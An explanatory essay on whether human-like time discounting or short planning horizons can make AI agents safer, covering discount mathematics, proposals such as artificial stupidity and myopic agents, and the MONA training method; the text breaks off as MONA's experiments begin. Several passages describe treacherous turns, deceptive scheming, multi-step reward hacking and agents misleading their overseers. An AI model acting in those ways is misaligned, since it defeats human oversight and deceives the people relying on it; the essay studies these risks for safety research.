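# Importing human time discounting into AI planning horizons

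## Discount functions, planning horizons and what it means to import them

Time discounting means giving a reward less weight the longer it takes to arrive. Psychologists and economists have measured how steeply people discount. Designers of AI agents also build discounting into their systems, usually with a discount rate they chose because training went well with it. One proposal for making these agents safer is to take the rate, or the whole discount curve, from the human measurements, in the hope that a system as short-sighted as a person would have less use for long-term schemes.

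"Human time discounting" and an agent's "planning horizon" can each refer to several different things. The discount curve that best describes people is also mathematically awkward in a machine that has no fixed end date.

### Three discount functions

A discount function D(t) is the weight an agent now gives to a reward arriving after delay t. To value a plan, the agent multiplies each expected reward by its weight and adds up the results.

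Exponential discounting multiplies the value of a reward delayed by t by D(t) = γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1, so each further unit of delay removes the same fraction of the remaining value. With γ = 0.99 per day, a reward loses 1% of its value if it slips from today to tomorrow, and 1% if it slips from day 300 to day 301. The form goes back to a five-page article that the economist Paul Samuelson published in 1937. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) recounts that Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise a sum of utilities discounted this way, and that he disavowed any connection with welfare. *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fiévet, 2022) argues that the article was mainly about measuring utility and dealt with choice over time only indirectly. Economists nevertheless adopted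 the formula almost at once. Frederick and colleagues attribute this largely to its simplicity and its resemblance to compound interest.

Experiments on people and animals pointed to a different curve, hyperbolic discounting, in which D(t) = 1/(1 + kt) and k is the discount rate, here per day. The psychologist George Ainslie suggested 1/t in 1975, and Richard Herrnstein and James Mazur proposed the version with k in the 1980s. Value falls steeply at first, then more slowly. With k = 0.013, a figure from human data, a reward loses half its value over the first 77 days of delay, but the next halving takes 154 days and the one after that 308. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.99 per day halves the value every 69 days.

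The third form, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, keeps the steep early drop of the hyperbola but avoids its difficult algebra. Laibson (1997) adopted it for this reason in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, borrowing from Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak, who had used it in 1968 to model how one generation cares about the next. The weights run 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on, with β and δ both below 1. At the values Laibson plotted, β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99, the weight drops by about 41% between the present and the next period and by 1% per period after that. The impatience beyond ordinary exponential discounting therefore applies only when comparing the present with later periods, not when comparing later periods with each other.

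### What a discount of 0.99 per step amounts to

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect numerical rewards. At each time step, the agent observes, acts and receives a reward. It tries to maximise the return, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines in the standard way as the next reward, plus γ times the one after, plus γ² times the one after that, and so on.

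Exponential weights are widely used in the field largely because they make returns easy to calculate. The return from now on equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next step on. An agent that can estimate the value of its next state therefore needs only one multiplication and one addition to estimate the value of its current one, and these updates converge when rewards are bounded and γ is below 1. Hyperbolic weights don't allow this shortcut, because the ratio between one day's weight and the next keeps changing.

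An agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 has no strict limit on how far ahead it looks, since powers of 0.99 never reach zero. Engineers use a rule of thumb for the horizon, 1/(1 − γ) steps, which gives 100 steps here; *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine* (2026) states it in those terms. The weights 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 + … add up to exactly 100, the same total as full weight on 100 steps and none on the rest. The discount can also be read as a 1% chance of dying at each step, which gives the agent an average life of 100 steps. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, mention this reading as a philosophical justification for the exponential form. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), which calls 0.99 the standard setting, likewise writes the 100 steps as an expected value.

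An average is not an edge, though. About 37% of the agent's total weight lies beyond step 100.

A step also has no fixed length. An agent that acts once a second with γ = 0.99 has a horizon of under two minutes, and one that acts once a day has a horizon of more than three months. The engine controllers' designers dealt with this by first choosing a horizon in physical time and then solving for γ, so a controller acting every 10 time units with a horizon of 100 units got γ = 0.9. Anyone who imports a human discount rate per day has to convert it to the agent's step length in the same way.

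### Gradual discounts, hard horizons and an infinite sum

A planning horizon, in the strict sense, is the point beyond which an agent ignores all consequences. The agent's discount function is 1 up to some delay H and 0 after that. The difference from a steep gradual discount is relevant to safety, because a large enough distant reward can outweigh immediate ones under a gradual discount, but no reward beyond a hard horizon can. At γ = 0.99, for example, a reward a thousand steps away keeps a weight of about 0.00004, so it would still outweigh any immediate reward if it were more than about 23,000 times larger.

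A planning horizon can be fixed, as when an agent cares about nothing after a set date, or receding, meaning that it moves forward as the agent acts. Lattimore and Hutter class the fixed horizon as consistent over time and the receding horizon as inconsistent.

Theorists compare gradual discounts with hard ones using the effective horizon, the delay within which all but a chosen share of the total discount weight falls. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) gives its practical meaning. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the chosen share is 5%, ignoring everything past the effective horizon changes the normalised value of any plan by at most 0.05. For exponential discounting, Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the horizon as the logarithm of the chosen share divided by the logarithm of γ, rounded up. With γ = 0.99, the horizon is 299 steps for a 5% share, about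 three times the 100 steps given by the rule of thumb, and 69 steps for a 50% share. A claim that an agent "looks 100 steps ahead" therefore means little without the share.

The table works this out for daily steps.

| Discounting | Weight at 1 day | Weight at 30 days | Weight at 365 days | Sum of all weights | Effective horizon (5% share) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.740 | 0.026 | 100 | 299 days |
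| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.6, δ = 0.99 | 0.594 | 0.444 | 0.015 | 60.4 | 298 days |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.013 | 0.987 | 0.719 | 0.174 | infinite | none |
| Hard horizon at 100 days | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100 | 95 days |

The hyperbolic and exponential rows are close over a month. After a year, the hyperbolic weight is nearly seven times the exponential one. After ten years, it is still 2%, while the exponential weight is effectively zero.

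The sum in the hyperbolic row is infinite. For every delay of a day or more, 1/(1 + kt) is at least 1/(1 + k) times 1/t, and the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit because 1/3 and 1/4 together exceed a half, as do the next four terms, the next eight, and so on. The growth is slow. With k = 0.013, the weights add up to about 135 over the first year, 299 over ten years and 475 over a century. Because the total is infinite, any finite stretch of time holds a zero share of it, so a pure hyperbolic agent has no finite effective horizon.

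This matters for an agent that expects to run indefinitely. One unit of reward every day and two units every day both have infinite value on this curve, so an agent comparing the totals has no reason to prefer the second. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022) proved a version of the result for continuous time in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*. They make the total finite in the way Lattimore and Hutter suggest, by raising the denominator to a power greater than 1.

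The remedy works, but the effective horizon then depends heavily on the power chosen. With k = 0.013 and a 5% share, a power of 2 gives a horizon of about four years, a power of 1.5 gives 84 years, and a power of 1.1 gives roughly two trillion years. A designer who picks the power for mathematical convenience therefore also sets the horizon. The alternative is to give the task an end date, which makes the sum finite from the start and limits the horizon directly.

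### A preference reversal, worked through

Suppose an agent with k = 0.013 can have $100 now or $101 tomorrow. Tomorrow's $101 is worth 101/1.013, or $99.70, so the agent takes the $100. If both offers are thirty days later, the $100 on day 30 is worth 100/1.39, or $71.94, and the $101 on day 31 is worth 101/1.403, or $71.99. The agent now prefers to wait the extra day.

The later reward of $101 is 1% larger than the earlier $100, which makes up for a loss of up to 0.99% of value. Waiting from today until tomorrow reduces the value by 1.28%, so the agent prefers $100 today. Waiting from day 30 to day 31 reduces it by only 0.93%, so the agent prefers the $101. At this discount rate, the preference switches when the earlier payment is about 23 days away. An agent that plans a month ahead to take the $101 will therefore abandon its plan as the payments get closer, although it has learned nothing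 new. This is called a preference reversal, and an agent prone to it is dynamically inconsistent.

An exponential agent with γ = 0.99 per day would also take $100 today, since tomorrow's $101 is worth $99.99 to it. But it would make the same choice if both payments were postponed by thirty days ($73.97 against $73.96) or by any other delay, because both values shrink in the same proportion.

Rasmusen (2008), in *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting*, argues that the reversal depends on whether the agent measures delay from the present or from a fixed date, and not only on the shape of the curve. If the hyperbola is anchored to the day the agent made its plan, the two payments still have weights of 0.719 and 0.713 on day 30, so the agent still waits for the $101. The reversal occurs when the hyperbola moves with the agent, so that its steep part is always at the present. Among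 curves that move this way, only the exponential avoids reversals, a result that goes back to Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*.

In the reversal experiments that Frederick and colleagues list, subjects answered the near question and the far question at the same time. Nobody brought them back thirty days later to see whether they had changed their minds. Concluding that they would have requires the extra, though plausible, assumption that they would apply the same discount curve to delays measured from that later date.

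### Three ways to import human time preference

The most literal way to import human discounting is to fit the agent's discount function to human choices. Researchers ask people to choose between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones, estimate the discount parameter k from the answers, and write the resulting curve into the agent's objective. Schultheis and colleagues devised a method for recovering the parameters of a discount function from a record of sequential decisions, though they tested it on two simulated problems and not on people. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, trained a single network to estimate values under many discount factors γ at once and combined the estimates to approximate hyperbolic discounting. Schultheis and colleagues object that the resulting policy stays the same over time and so doesn't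 reproduce preference reversals. This is a defect only if the designer wants those reversals. A designer can therefore copy the human curve without copying the human habit of abandoning plans, and anyone who proposes to "use human discounting" should say which of the two they mean.

A designer could also copy how many steps ahead people plan. This is a limit on thinking and need not reflect any preference about time. A chess player who calculates four moves ahead still cares about winning on move forty. *POMRL* (2022) makes a similar distinction formally in reinforcement learning, using a "guidance" discount factor for planning and a higher evaluation discount factor for scoring the result. When the agent has only a rough model of its environment, planning with the lower factor can give better results even when they are scored with the higher one, because errors in the model accumulate over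 long plans. The best planning horizon lengthens as the data improve. Human planning depth may be short for a similar reason. If so, copying it into a machine with a much better model would import a handicap along with whatever safety it brought. Planning depth is also measured in moves, whereas k is measured per day, and no general rule converts one into the other.

Human time discounting could also enter a language model unintentionally, through its training text. The model learns to continue human writing, which often describes people taking money now, putting off the dentist or saving for retirement. It could pick up a pattern of choices over time from this material without any discount factor in its code. Its designers could then discover the pattern only by testing the model's choices, and they would have no parameter to adjust if they disliked it.

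### Myopia in preferences and myopia in training

In this literature, myopia means giving little or no weight to later consequences. The word can describe an agent's preferences, in which case the trained system picks a near reward over a far one. It can also describe a training procedure that gives the system credit only for results that follow soon after an action. Those who propose importing human time discounting hope to shape the system's preferences, but designers usually set a number in the training procedure.

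The discount factor used to train an agent can differ from the one in the goal it is scored on. *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks* (2022) reports an experiment on tasks of up to 2,000 steps, where the goal was to maximize total undiscounted reward. Agents were trained with γ set to 0.99, 0.9975 or 1, and all were scored on that goal. Lower discount factors gave better final scores in all three task families, even though at 0.99 a reward a thousand steps away counts for almost nothing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, however, reports that performance dropped when the 1/(1 − γ) horizon was shorter than the episode. Neither experiment offered the trained networks a choice between near and far rewards, so their preferences remain unknown. The results are still a good reason not to infer an agent's preferences from the γ in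 its training code.

OpenAI Five, which OpenAI trained to play the team video game Dota 2 at professional level, had several horizons at once. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) reports that its designers set γ to 1 − 1/6300, which by the rule of thumb gives a horizon of nearly 14 minutes of play. The learning algorithm, however, traced errors back through only 16 time steps, or 2.1 seconds. The trained system played games lasting up to an hour. An inspector who concluded from the 2.1-second window in the training code that the agent was harmlessly short-sighted would have been badly wrong.

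## The case for giving an AI human time preferences

The safety argument for human time preferences starts from the more general idea that an AI with human limits should be easier to control than one without them. In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) developed this idea for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could handle the full range of tasks people can. They call an AI "artificially stupid" at a task if its designers have deliberately limited it to match human performance. Video game programmers already do this when they make computer opponents with perfect aim miss their first shot.

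### Capping an AI at human level

Trazzi and Yampolskiy worry that an AGI without such limits would become far more capable than people, who could then lose control of it. They would allow it fewer operations per second than a human brain and slow its access to its memory. They consider more than 10 gigabytes of storage unsafe, because the system could then carry an offline copy of Wikipedia. They would also stop it from rewriting its own code, and they expect that a machine no smarter than a human couldn't persuade people to rewrite the code for it.

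Hardware limits are not enough on their own, since a slow machine can still reason better than a person. Trazzi and Yampolskiy therefore suggest building in human biases as well, and list fourteen that could make an AGI safer. Status quo bias would make inaction attractive to it. The spotlight effect, people's tendency to overestimate how many others are watching them, would lead it to behave the same way under light supervision as under heavy. The planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long one's own projects will take, is the bias on the list closest to time preference. Trazzi and Yampolskiy expect it to prevent an AGI from successfully planning a takeover or a "treacherous turn", Nick Bostrom's term for when an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on its supervisors once it is strong.

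Their list includes neither hyperbolic discounting nor present bias, the habit of overvaluing whatever is available now. Adding these extends the original idea and arguably improves it. The planning fallacy impairs an agent's competence, which might cause a takeover to fail, but it could also make the agent readier to attempt one by leading it to underestimate the difficulty. People regularly start large projects under this fallacy and often finish them, though late. A steep discount would act earlier, when the agent decides whether a takeover is worth starting.

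Trazzi and Yampolskiy acknowledge that their design assumes AGI will come from neural networks that emulate the parts of the human brain, and that a system under such heavy restrictions may not be generally intelligent. They also acknowledge that the design provides no way to build a safe superintelligence, and they advise caution in using the biases because some can produce irrational behaviour. The 10-gigabyte storage limit already looks unrealistic, as large language models commonly take up far more.

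Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2020) restated the argument in *Artificial Stupidity*, keeping the hardware limits but leaving out the list of biases. They asked data scientists to collect standardised measurements of human limits in one place, where any AI researcher could look them up. Discount rates would be natural candidates, since psychologists have measured them for decades, although the article's examples concern memory, processing and speed.

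Yampolskiy himself helped set out a critique of artificial stupidity. In *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory*, Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy (2020) contrast it with a rival approach that they call "eternal creativity". On the rival view, the important ability is consciously creating and understanding new explanations, which humans can do and no present AI can. Nobody can predict the future ideas of a system with this ability, whatever its level of intelligence, so holding it to human level would not make it controllable. Supporters of this view would enhance the abilities of both people and machines, and they argue that a ban on such systems would not stop malicious developers. Aliman and colleagues do not choose between the two approaches and say that time will show which, if either, works.

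This objection seems stronger against an intelligence cap than against a short time preference. Even if we can't predict what schemes an agent will think of, we may still have reason to expect that it won't sacrifice much today for a reward in ten years.

### Deception that pays too late

*Can time preferences make AI safe?*, a forum post by a self-described non-expert, applies time preference to deception. The author reasons that a deceptive AI gives up some utility now and in the near future for much more later. It needs some time, t1, to think of a scheme. It then has to carry it out, and the large gains arrive only at a later time, t2. By then people have probably noticed that its goals differ from theirs.

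The proposed remedy is to set a date after which the AI's utility drops to zero and stays there. The author's example is an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, with a horizon of one week. If a scheme takes a day to devise and two years to produce any benefit, the oracle has time to think of it but nothing to gain from it. The oracle might even describe the scheme to its users, because a truthful answer might bring it some utility within the week. The author suggests that such an oracle could help monitor other AIs.

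Unlike Trazzi and Yampolskiy's cap, this restriction does not limit the system's intelligence. The system must know how much time has passed, and the author recommends generating that information locally from a physical process the system cannot alter, possibly radioactive decay. The scheme also depends on harmful deception being slow, as the author acknowledges. The author claims only that an oracle might be free of deception if its horizon is short enough or large-scale deception takes too long.

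The post proposes a fixed planning horizon rather than a human discount curve. At k = 0.013 per day, a reward two years away keeps about 9.5% of its value, so a scheme whose reward was more than about ten and a half times that of honest work today could still attract an agent with the human curve. It is therefore less certain that plans with late rewards lose their appeal under the human curve than under a cut-off. However, a fixed cut-off makes the oracle indifferent to damage that appears after the date and gives it no reason to do anything useful once the date has passed, whereas the human curve always leaves some weight on later consequences. Supporters of the human curve can also argue that it is a reasonable way to deal with an uncertain future.

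### The human curve as a response to risk

A preference reversal can be a sensible reaction to risk. Fedus and colleagues give the example of a stranger who offers $1 million now or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the money now because the stranger may not return. But they would wait the extra day if both payments were a year away, because a promise that has held for a year will probably hold for one more day.

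The evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou put this reasoning into mathematical form in 1998. Suppose a reward faces a constant hazard rate λ, the risk per day that it disappears or that the agent dies before collecting it. The chance that the agent can still collect the reward after t days is e^(−λt). An agent that knows λ and has no other reason for impatience should multiply the reward by this chance, which is exponential discounting with γ = e^(−λ).

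Usually the agent doesn't know λ. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* explains what it should do in that case, which is to weight each possible hazard rate by the probability that it is the true one and take the average. Sozou's choice for these probabilities was an exponential distribution with mean k, whose density is (1/k)e^(−λ/k). It treats low hazards as more likely than high ones. The average chance of survival is then

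∫₀^∞ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) ∫₀^∞ e^(−λ(1/k + t)) dλ = (1/k) × 1/(1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt).

The result is exactly the hyperbolic discount function. The curve flattens because long survival is evidence of a low hazard. The expected hazard after t days is k/(1 + kt), so with k = 0.013 it falls from 1.3% per day at the start to about 0.23% per day for a reward that has survived a year.

The derivation makes the human curve look less like a defect, but it doesn't make the curve especially short-sighted. An agent certain that the hazard was 1.3% per day would give a reward a year away a weight of 0.009. The uncertain agent gives it 0.174, twenty times as much. Uncertainty increases the weight on distant rewards because the average includes some worlds in which the hazard is very low.

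The exact shape also depends on the hazards having an exponential distribution. Fedus and colleagues show that if every hazard between 0 and k is equally likely, the weight becomes (1 − e^(−kt))/(kt), which also flattens with delay but isn't a hyperbola. Schultheis and colleagues use gamma distributions, a more flexible family that produces the hyperbola with its denominator raised to a power. The sum of the weights (strictly, the integral over continuous time) is the agent's expected lifetime. For the plain hyperbola, where the power is 1, hazards close to zero are likely enough to make it infinite. A power above 1 makes such hazards rare enough for the expected lifetime to be finite.

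*A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* identifies two assumptions in Sozou's account: people's estimate of the chance of receiving a reward falls hyperbolically with delay, and they value the reward at its expected value. Dislike of waiting plays no part. If the account is right, k measures how risky delay seems to people. A server in a data centre faces different risks from a person or a foraging animal, so the same reasoning would give an AI a k fitted to its own circumstances. The argument concerns a single choice made at the start, and it leaves open whether an agent that updates its hazard estimate as it survives will keep to its plans.

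### The human curve as a product of poor foresight

An agent can also behave as if it discounts hyperbolically without being impatient or fearing that the reward will disappear. Gabaix and Laibson (2022), in *Myopia and Discounting*, study agents who value all times equally but find distant events hard to evaluate. They compare such an agent to a driver who cares about the impact of hitting a pothole ahead, but thinks the pothole is small and discovers too late that it is large.

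In the model, the agent imagines a future event and gets a signal of its value. The signal equals the true value plus random noise, and the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay. The agent also has a prior, a belief about how good events of this type usually are. It combines the two by Bayes' rule, relying less on the signal when the signal is noisier. Its best estimate is

prior mean + D(t) × (signal − prior mean), with D(t) = 1/(1 + αt),

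where α is the noise variance added per period divided by the variance of true values across events. If the prior mean is zero, the agent's average estimate is simply the true value multiplied by D(t). An observer would take it for a hyperbolic discounter. With α = 0.013 per day, the noise reaches the same variance as the events themselves after 77 days, which is the delay at which value halves.

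A prior mean other than zero can make a distant harm look like a benefit. In one of Gabaix and Laibson's examples, the prior mean is 1 and α is 0.1 per period. An event truly worth 3 looks worth 2 on average from ten periods away and 1.5 from thirty. An event truly worth −1 looks worth 0 on average from ten periods away and 0.5 from thirty, so at thirty periods the agent would on average welcome something that will harm it. An ordinary discounter shrinks distant harms towards zero but never mistakes them for benefits.

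Like hyperbolic discounters, these agents reverse their preferences, but they do so because they foresee an event more clearly as it approaches. They don't want to commit themselves to an earlier plan, because their later judgement is better informed. The model also predicts less discounting in agents that are more intelligent, have more experience of the subject or have more time to think. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment by Tommy Blanchard and Benjamin Hayden in which monkeys acted as if they discounted rewards by 10% per second in an abstract computer task, but discounted very little when the task resembled foraging. This is hard to reconcile with an animal applying one fixed discount rate to everything. Gabaix and Laibson don't claim that poor foresight explains all human impatience, and they expect it to operate alongside present bias and ordinary time preference.

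To the extent that their explanation holds, it complicates the case for importing the curve. They say that discounting caused by poor foresight carries no normative weight and would vanish if people were fully informed. Writing the curve into an AI's objective would turn a human forecasting problem into a permanent preference. A designer could instead leave the AI patient and limit its foresight to human level, which is close to Trazzi and Yampolskiy's idea. Human-like discounting would then appear without being programmed, but it would fade as the system gained experience, computing time or skill, which developers usually try to give it.

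### Building an agent that discounts hyperbolically

Whatever its justification, the human curve is feasible to implement. The one-step updates of standard reinforcement learning need a constant γ, but Fedus and colleagues get round this by writing the hyperbola as a weighted average of exponentials:

1/(1 + kt) = ∫₀¹ w(γ) γ^t dγ, with w(γ) = (1/k) γ^(1/k − 1).

This is Sozou's integral again, with γ substituted for e^(−λ). The simplest case is k = 1, where every γ between 0 and 1 gets the same weight. The average of γ over that range is 1/2, the average of γ² is 1/3 and the average of γ³ is 1/4. These are the hyperbolic weights at delays of one, two and three steps.

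The same averaging works for whole streams of reward, so the agent can multiply its value estimate for each γ by the weight w(γ), add up the results, and pick the action with the highest total. Fedus and colleagues used a network whose main part is shared, with a small separate output for each γ, so the extra estimates take little computation.

A finite set of γ values only approximates the hyperbolic curve, and the researchers cap γ because values very close to 1 can make training unstable. This affects the curve at long delays, which are most relevant to long-term schemes. Any finite mixture of exponentials eventually falls at the rate of its largest γ, so beyond some delay the agent discounts exponentially and gives distant rewards less weight than a true hyperbolic discounter would. This error may improve safety. It also gives the agent a finite effective horizon, which a true hyperbolic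 discounter lacks.

The first test of the method used a small environment called Pathworld, where the agent makes a single choice among several paths. The second path takes four steps and gives a reward of 2, the third takes nine steps and gives a reward of 3, and so on. The agent trained with hyperbolic discounting and no risk of dying. In the evaluation, it could die on the way, at a hidden hazard rate drawn for each episode from Sozou's distribution with k = 0.05. The hyperbolic agent's value estimates had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best agent with a single γ.

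The practical advantage was smaller than these figures suggest. An agent with γ tuned to 0.975 still chose the correct path, even though it misjudged what the paths were worth. When the hazard came from a uniform distribution, the errors were close, at 0.235 for the hyperbolic agent and 0.266 for the exponential one. Doubling k in the agent while leaving the environment unchanged raised its error from 0.002 to 0.493. The benefit therefore depends on how well the agent's curve matches the risk in its environment, and a k copied from human experiments would match only by chance.

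In the larger test, on Atari 2600 video games, Fedus and colleagues added their method to Rainbow, a strong existing game-playing agent. The hyperbolic version scored better than the original in 14 of 19 randomly chosen games. To find the source of the improvement, they tested a second version that also learned values for many γ at once but chose its actions using a single exponential discount. It did nearly as well, and the difference was not significant. Learning about several horizons had improved the network, while acting on hyperbolic values had added little or nothing measurable. The researchers were not surprised, because Atari games contain little of the uncertain hazard that would make hyperbolic discounting useful.

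The Atari result matters to the safety proposal mainly because it shows that designers can give an agent an approximately hyperbolic objective without an obvious loss of performance. It gives no evidence that the resulting agent is safer, which the researchers weren't testing. They also note that a real agent's hazard may depend on its own behaviour. An agent can take precautions against a real hazard, but its actions don't change a discount curve in its objective.

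Schultheis and colleagues built a more exact version in continuous time. They derived an equation that the best policy must satisfy under any discount function, and trained a neural network to satisfy it at randomly sampled states and times. The value of a state now depends on elapsed time as well as the state. In one of their two test problems, a simulated person chooses between spending income right away and investing it for later interest. Under hyperbolic discounting, the person spends at first and later switches to investing, because having survived so far suggests that the risk is low. The choice does not change with time under exponential discounting.

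The researchers call this switch a preference reversal, but the simulated investor becomes more patient with time, whereas the familiar human reversal is towards impatience. To reproduce the human reversal, a designer would need a hyperbolic discount curve that always starts from the agent's current time.

Schultheis and colleagues infer a person's discount function from the moments when the person switches from spending to investing. At each switch, the two actions should be worth the same to that person, so the researchers search for the discount parameters that make the two values as nearly equal as possible across all observed switches. The method currently needs a complete model of the environment and a limited set of actions, and they expect it to become slow when there are many possible states.

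## The case for a short horizon chosen by engineers

A second position is that short-sightedness can make an AI safer, but there is no reason to copy the human degree of it. On this view, the safe horizon depends on how far ahead the AI's overseer can judge whether an action is a good idea, so engineers should set the horizon to match that ability. The overseer, which evaluates what the AI does, can be a person, a team or another AI system.

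### An agent that plans N steps ahead

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) gives a formal design for one version of this idea. Its short-time-horizon agent learns a model of its environment from past observations. At each time step, the agent uses the model to simulate the next N steps, finds the course of action that earns the most reward in the simulation, and takes the first of those actions in the real world. It then observes the result and repeats the process. This is a receding horizon, since the agent can run forever but each simulation stops after N steps. Holtman calls the simulated world counterfactual because the designer has deliberately made it inaccurate.

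Holtman expects the agent never to start a plan that invests in new capabilities if the benefits come only after more than N steps. Overseers would then have fewer possible motives to consider when they try to work out where an action is leading. But an agent with a horizon of a week could still acquire extra computers if they sped up its work within that week, even if they also made it more powerful a year later.

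The short horizon also makes it easier to write a safe reward function, the rule that scores outcomes for the agent. A mistake about the value of far-future events has no immediate safety implications if the agent never considers them. As with the one-week oracle, the drawback is that the agent has no reason to avoid harm that appears after its horizon. Holtman also argues that people could exploit the agent's short-sightedness if they ever had to fight it.

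Holtman does not claim that the design is safe on its own. An agent that learns as it acts may have a wrong model of the world, or do damage with a random action it takes to learn. He argues that no technique can provably reduce such risks to zero, and recommends giving any powerful agent several redundant safety mechanisms. A receding horizon can also lead an agent to postpone a worthwhile task endlessly, which is a main complaint of people who want agents to keep to their plans.

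Holtman leaves the value of N open. One reason to keep it small is that a cut-off makes the number of possible plans finite, so a checker could in principle go through all of them. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), a theoretical paper, makes this point and gives the drawback that the agent becomes blind to long-term consequences. A finite number of plans can still be far too many to check. An agent with ten possible actions at each step has 100,000 possible five-step plans and 10²⁰ possible twenty-step plans.

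### Agents that care only about the present step

The shortest possible horizon is a single step. In the forum post *Open Problems with Myopia*, Xu and Hubinger (2021) ask whether an agent with this horizon would be free of deception. They hope that such an agent would have nothing to gain from deception, which is also the hope behind the one-week oracle. They use "myopia" to describe the agent's preferences, and they warn that myopic training might not produce it.

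Xu and Hubinger test the idea on an imaginary button. Pressing it gives the agent 1 point in the current episode and takes away 10 in the next. An agent that doesn't press gives up reward now for more later, as a deceptive agent does, so the designer wants an agent that reliably presses. Xu and Hubinger describe several ways in which even a reward-maximising agent that cares only about the current episode might not press.

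The agent may reason that its predecessor in the last episode thought exactly as it does. If it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, so the agent gets 1 − 10 = −9 points. If it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained, so the agent gets 0. Refraining therefore looks 9 points better, even to an agent that cares nothing for its successor. Treating one's own choice as evidence of what similar agents choose is called superrationality.

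An agent's uncertainty about its own position in time can have the same effect. Suppose the 10-point penalty falls on every agent after step 1,000, and the agent doesn't know which step it is at. Pressing gains 1 point but loses 10 if the agent is past step 1,000. If the chance of that is above 10%, an agent that cares only about the present step should not press. Similarly, an AI that can't tell whether it is in training or already in use might behave deceptively in case the deception pays off immediately.

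Another problem is that a deployed AI might defer to the values of its earlier versions, by the same reasoning as in a decision theory puzzle called counterfactual mugging. In the puzzle, an agent can take 1 point for itself, or give up 1 point to give its predecessor 10. The predecessor may be predicting this choice to decide whether the agent should exist at all, so the agent might give up a point even though taking one seems the obvious choice.

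Finally, a myopic agent can have the wrong goal. If its goal is "do not press the button", it can pursue that goal one step at a time and never press the button. Any sequence of actions is consistent with some myopic goal, so myopia alone cannot show that an agent is safe. Xu and Hubinger think training is unlikely to produce such goals in practice.

One remedy suggested in the post is a deliberately "dumb decision theory". An agent using it would never cooperate with copies of itself for superrational reasons, never doubt who or where it is, and never pay in a counterfactual mugging. It would also never turn itself into another kind of agent or build one. This last condition is hard to meet. Causal decision theory, which counts only what a choice causes, satisfies several of the others, but an agent using it could often gain by rewriting itself. One commenter expected that controlling an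 AI's beliefs this precisely would be about as hard as aligning it. Another argued that common training methods already push reward-seeking agents to defect in such dilemmas, given suitable training environments. No experiment in the post settles the matter. The problems arise only for agents sophisticated enough to reason about their own copies and predecessors.

### Moving foresight from the agent to its overseer

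An agent that cares only about the present step also can't do much. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a way round this with *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), a method from the AI company Google DeepMind. Here the short horizon belongs to the training procedure.

The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking. An agent hacks its reward when it earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want, and the hacking is multi-step when it takes at least two steps together to get that reward. Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing the bad behaviour and changing the reward. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to fail once agents find long strategies that no human understands, especially if an early step corrupts the evaluation of a later one.

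Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise the return, which counts later rewards as well as the immediate one. At each step, MONA drops the later rewards and trains the agent to maximise

r^I + r^A,

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. It is like training a chess player by having a coach mark each move for its promise while ignoring who wins the game. In practice, the designers cut each recorded episode into single-step episodes, add the approval to the reward for each step, and update the network as usual.

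The trained agent can therefore make useful long-term moves, provided the overseer recognises them as useful. Farquhar and colleagues prove that with ideal approval, which correctly values each next state under the best possible policy, MONA produces an optimal policy for the original reward. If the approval instead reflects how well an expert would do from the next state, the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. Both proofs assume perfect optimisation, and the designer must still find a way to obtain such approval.

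The main theorem is about what the agent has an incentive to control, and it uses a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show which variables affect which others. An agent has a control incentive on a variable if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that variable, to something it is rewarded for. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the next state, which affects the one after, and so on to every later reward. The agent therefore has an incentive to control all later states and rewards.

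Under MONA, later rewards do not count towards the objective for the current action. The agent has a control incentive only on the next state, the immediate reward and the approval. It gains nothing by setting up a hack for its future self to complete, but it still gains by misleading the overseer about the current action. Xu and Hubinger describe the same difficulty with an agent that plans a novel full of pro-AI propaganda. The overseer may be persuaded by the novel if they read it, and can't judge it well if they don't.

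### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small environments. In the two that used language models, both methods received the same rewards. The only difference was that ordinary training credited the first step with the reward from the second.

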